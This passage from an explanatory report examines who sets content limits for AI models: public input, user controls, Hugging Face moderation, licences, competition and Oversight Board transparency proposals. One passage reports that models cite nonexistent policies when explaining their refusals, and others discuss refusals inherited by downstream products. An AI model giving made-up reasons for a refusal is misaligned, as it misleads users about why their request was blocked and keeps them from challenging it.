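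The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models trained on the two versions did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and users found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, though the two models reflected similar political views. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

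The method left the hardest disagreements unresolved, though a content policy often has to settle them. The voters fell into two groups of opinion, and Anthropic kept statements that both groups supported. It left out divisive ones, such as a proposal to put the needs of marginalised communities first and another to put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare.

OpenAI has asked the public about its Model Spec, which it had already written. It ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people before updating the document in February 2025. *Collective alignment* (2025), which OpenAI published that August, reports on a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide. Participants ranked possible replies to contested requests, and OpenAI compared their preferences with the Spec. The preferences largely matched it, and OpenAI changed parts of the Spec where they did not. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective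 Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports 80 percent agreement and mentions new guidance on political content. Because the survey led to changes in a document, its effect on the models is harder to see than in Anthropic's experiment.

The participants came from more than 50 countries, with an average of roughly 20 from each, far too few to represent any one country. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public input as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. That is a lot to expect of a survey whose organiser chooses the questions and decides which answers to adopt.

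A binding vote would create a different problem, because majorities often want to restrict unpopular speech. A report published by the free speech group FIRE describes survey results in which people were comfortable with both companies and governments strictly limiting what chatbots generate. Someone who wants to mock a popular religion or defend a hated minority might face more restrictions under public control than under a company's control. Public input seems better suited to choosing defaults, such as how a chatbot should handle a dispute over abortion, than to deciding what to ban for everyone.

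### The user

Users could also set many of the limits themselves. People disagree about swearing, sex and gore, and no single default will suit both a horror writer and a primary school. If only the user sees the result, there is little reason for anyone else to set the limit. In February 2025 OpenAI committed to letting people customise its models, and xAI says it aims to "maximize" user control. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would be able to ask ChatGPT for erotica, though the company later postponed the change. Open-weight models give users the most control, since anyone who downloads one can retrain it.

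However, the user isn't always the person who gets hurt. The women whom Grok digitally undressed had no say in its settings. The same problem can arise when users choose the model as well as the prompt, as on Civitai, a website where people share image models. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how users could combine a model of a celebrity with another made for pornography. A stalker with enough photographs could train a model of a private person. Civitai also let users offer rewards for models of particular real people.

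Civitai's rules forbade sexual images of real people, and in 2023 they limited pictures of real people to what a "conservative high school dress code" would allow. But staff reviewed new images only if the model's uploader had labelled it as representing a real person or a child, and people making abusive images had good reason not to label their models. When the site began removing models, one user spent an hour downloading all the celebrity models. The news site 404 Media reported that Civitai banned models of real people altogether in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies.

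User control works well for settings that affect only the user, such as how bluntly a chatbot argues or how much blood appears in a story, but it is a poor way to decide how someone may use another person's face in generated images.

### How Hugging Face sets limits

Hugging Face, a New York company, runs the largest general website for sharing AI models. It has to decide which of its users' models to host, and in 2022 it had no content policy. That summer the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on a dataset of more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" message board. He let it post there more than 30,000 times, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name GPT-4chan. One visitor fed it harmless tweets and got back a racial slur and an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

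Hugging Face debated the model on its public discussion page. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, disapproved of the experiment but at first said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that let visitors run it with a click. The staff later blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers might have used this one to study hate speech. An employee explained that the company had found no licence or access control that would limit the model to research.

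Hugging Face published its first content policy that August. The policy set rules for comments but only invited discussion about models. In June 2023 the company replaced it with a single list that covered both, including "Content that harms others" and anything that violates "an applicable License". It said it would consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. This gives the staff a great deal of discretion, but a model's harm depends on what people later do with it, so the staff can't judge it as they would a photograph.

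Hugging Face can also make a model harder to use without removing it. It can turn off the online demonstration, limit the model's visibility or require people to accept a licence and share their contact details. These measures mostly deter casual users. At the time of Gorwa and Veale's study, the site didn't verify the contact details, and anyone who had downloaded a model could run it elsewhere.

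In August 2023, Hugging Face applied the clause about licences to remove a model that apparently made Xi Jinping's voice sing. The company acted on a request and at first concealed who had made it. When journalists reported on the case, it said that the request had come from a rights holder. The licence of the model's underlying voice software prohibited "religious and political activities", and staff cited this to justify the removal. The site also removed a similar model with Winnie the Pooh, a common nickname for Xi, in its title, but published no request for that one.

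It is unclear whether Chinese officials were involved, but a hobby project's licence had become a rule against political satire on an American website. GitHub, a site for sharing software, handled a similar case differently. In 2021 it received a request from China to remove programs that imitated Xi's voice. It published the full request and apparently refused to remove the programs worldwide.

### Why licences are hard to enforce

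Licences for open-weight models often include a content policy. Between September 2022 and January 2023, the share of model pages on Hugging Face that used OpenRAIL, a popular family of such licences, rose from 0.5 percent to nearly 10 percent. The terms are difficult to enforce, partly because the developer can't see what people do on their own computers.

Even a developer that learns of a violation may have no legal remedy. These licences rely on copyright, and Klyman explains that it is unclear whether copyright protects a trained model, which is largely a long list of numbers. Suppose a developer releases a model, a second company retrains it, and a third uses the result to write fake reviews. The second company may have no duty to enforce the original terms against the third, and the developer may be unable to sue the third company because they have no agreement with each other.

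Licence wording can also be hard to interpret. The licence for Falcon 180B, a language model from Abu Dhabi, forbids using it to harm "living beings in any way", which, read literally, rules out advice on killing wasps. OpenRAIL licences restrict realistic depictions of people without disclosure, so someone has to decide which depictions are too realistic. Gorwa and Veale point out that no one obliges developers to enforce their own terms. Enforcement then falls to the hosting site, which may have to interpret the licences of thousands of models.

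Licence terms still have some effect, because companies with lawyers tend to obey them. A licence can keep a bank from using a model for surveillance, for example. It won't stop an anonymous harasser, but most people don't want to make forbidden content anyway.

### Does competition solve the problem?

If users can easily change services, it may matter less who writes each policy. Services differ enough to make switching worthwhile. In the 2025 test of controversial requests, Alibaba's model accepted 53 percent and xAI's accepted all of them. If design choices cause most of these differences, as The Future of Free Speech suggests, a company that wanted to attract frustrated users could loosen its rules without building a new model from scratch.

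Competition works less well for products built on someone else's model, because they can inherit its refusals. Suppose a human rights charity writes its newsletters with an app whose underlying model avoids criticising the king of Cambodia. The charity may not know which model the app uses, and the app's maker probably chose it for its price or quality. If the model writes something bland instead of refusing, the charity may never realise it has a reason to switch.

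Product makers can add restrictions fairly easily but may struggle to remove those trained into the model they use. Developers also commonly ban the use of their models to build rivals, which protects them from the competition that is supposed to keep them in check.

Switching services does not help people who appear in pictures they never requested. Competition can make their position worse, because a service may attract customers by refusing fewer requests. Competition is a reasonable check on overly strict rules about jokes and political essays, as long as users can see the rules, but it works poorly for rules that protect other people.

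### What the Oversight Board recommends

All of these arrangements work better when outsiders can see what a company is doing. The Board's July 2026 report asks AI companies to:

- disclose and explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, from training through to release and afterwards
- publish a policy on what they do when a government's demand conflicts with human rights standards
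- tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has blocked or changed an answer, and name the country and the restriction
- look for restrictive speech rules that a model has learned by accident, report them and correct them
- explain their safety measures to business and government customers in standard documents, such as system cards

Nicolas Suzor, a member of the Oversight Board, reduces these to transparency and "additional due diligence", with continuous assessment by independent experts. The companies have said little in public, and Tang reported that those asked about the study did not immediately reply.

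Some of the requests have precedents. The Board had earlier recommended that Meta tell users when it removes a post because of a government request, and Meta did so in 2024. But unlike a social network that removes a post, a developer may not know why its model refused to write a flyer. The Board found that models cite nonexistent policies when explaining their refusals, so a useful notice has to come from the filter or instruction that caused the block. If the refusal instead results from training, no such record exists, and only testing can reveal it.

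Disclosing government requests leaves a similar gap, because it would reveal an official letter but not self-censorship, which may have led to Midjourney's ban on images of Xi. The Board's proposal to disclose informal pressure as well would only partly close this gap.

In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission took up a related concern, asking for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert thinks the Board's problem is real but the commission's premise is speculative. Records of how a company trains and tests its models would help settle both questions.

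### What a reader can check

Someone choosing or judging a service can look for five things without having to decide who ought to be in charge:

| Check | Who does it | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Midjourney, OpenAI and xAI publish rules for users; Anthropic and OpenAI also publish rules for their models | Blocklists and the exact instructions to filters |
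| Notice and reasons | Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI did most in 2025 | The specific rule behind a refusal |
| Appeal | Anthropic and OpenAI, for account bans | A way to challenge one blocked request |
| Disclosure of government requests | Google did most in 2025; Hugging Face publishes takedown notices | Requests that affect how a model is trained |
| Outside testing | OpenAI has used outside testers; researchers can test many models through an API | Protection for researchers who break the rules while testing |

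The second row comes from Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, who gave each of those five companies 5 out of 6 for openness towards users. Meta got 3, DeepSeek 1 and Alibaba 0. The scores cover explanations, appeals and government requests together, so a company with a high score may still not give a clear reason for each refusal. Readers can check this by sending a request the service is likely to block and seeing whether the reply identifies a rule in the published policy.

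Appeals are more informative when a company publishes the results. No AI Lockout, an anonymous website about account bans, cites Anthropic's figures for one reporting period, in which the company banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and granted 1,700. About 1 ban in 28 led to an appeal, and about 1 appeal in 31 succeeded. The low success rate could mean that the bans were accurate or that the reviews were superficial. It can't show how many bans were mistakes, because most banned users never appealed, and many of the accounts may have belonged to spammers who opened new ones instead.

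These figures are still more useful than what was available a few years ago. Klyman cites transparency reports from 14 developers. Eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether users received a justification. Google had disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

Ranking Digital Rights' *F6. Data about government requests for content or account restriction* is a good checklist for reporting government requests, though it dates from 2018 and concerns internet companies in general. It recommends that companies report at least once a year how many requests they received and how many they obeyed, and that they publish copies of the originals. It also covers informal requests, such as when an official reports content through the form meant for ordinary users. The kind of request a report counts matters, because a company could publish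 every demand for a user's chat history, which is a privacy matter, without mentioning that a ministry had asked it to change the chatbot's answers.

Outside testing is the only one of the five checks that doesn't depend on what the company says about itself, but developers can make it risky for researchers. Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from their usage rules. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce those rules disproportionately against outside testing. A developer could easily fix this by promising not to ban people who test its filters in good faith, report what they find and keep any harmful output private.
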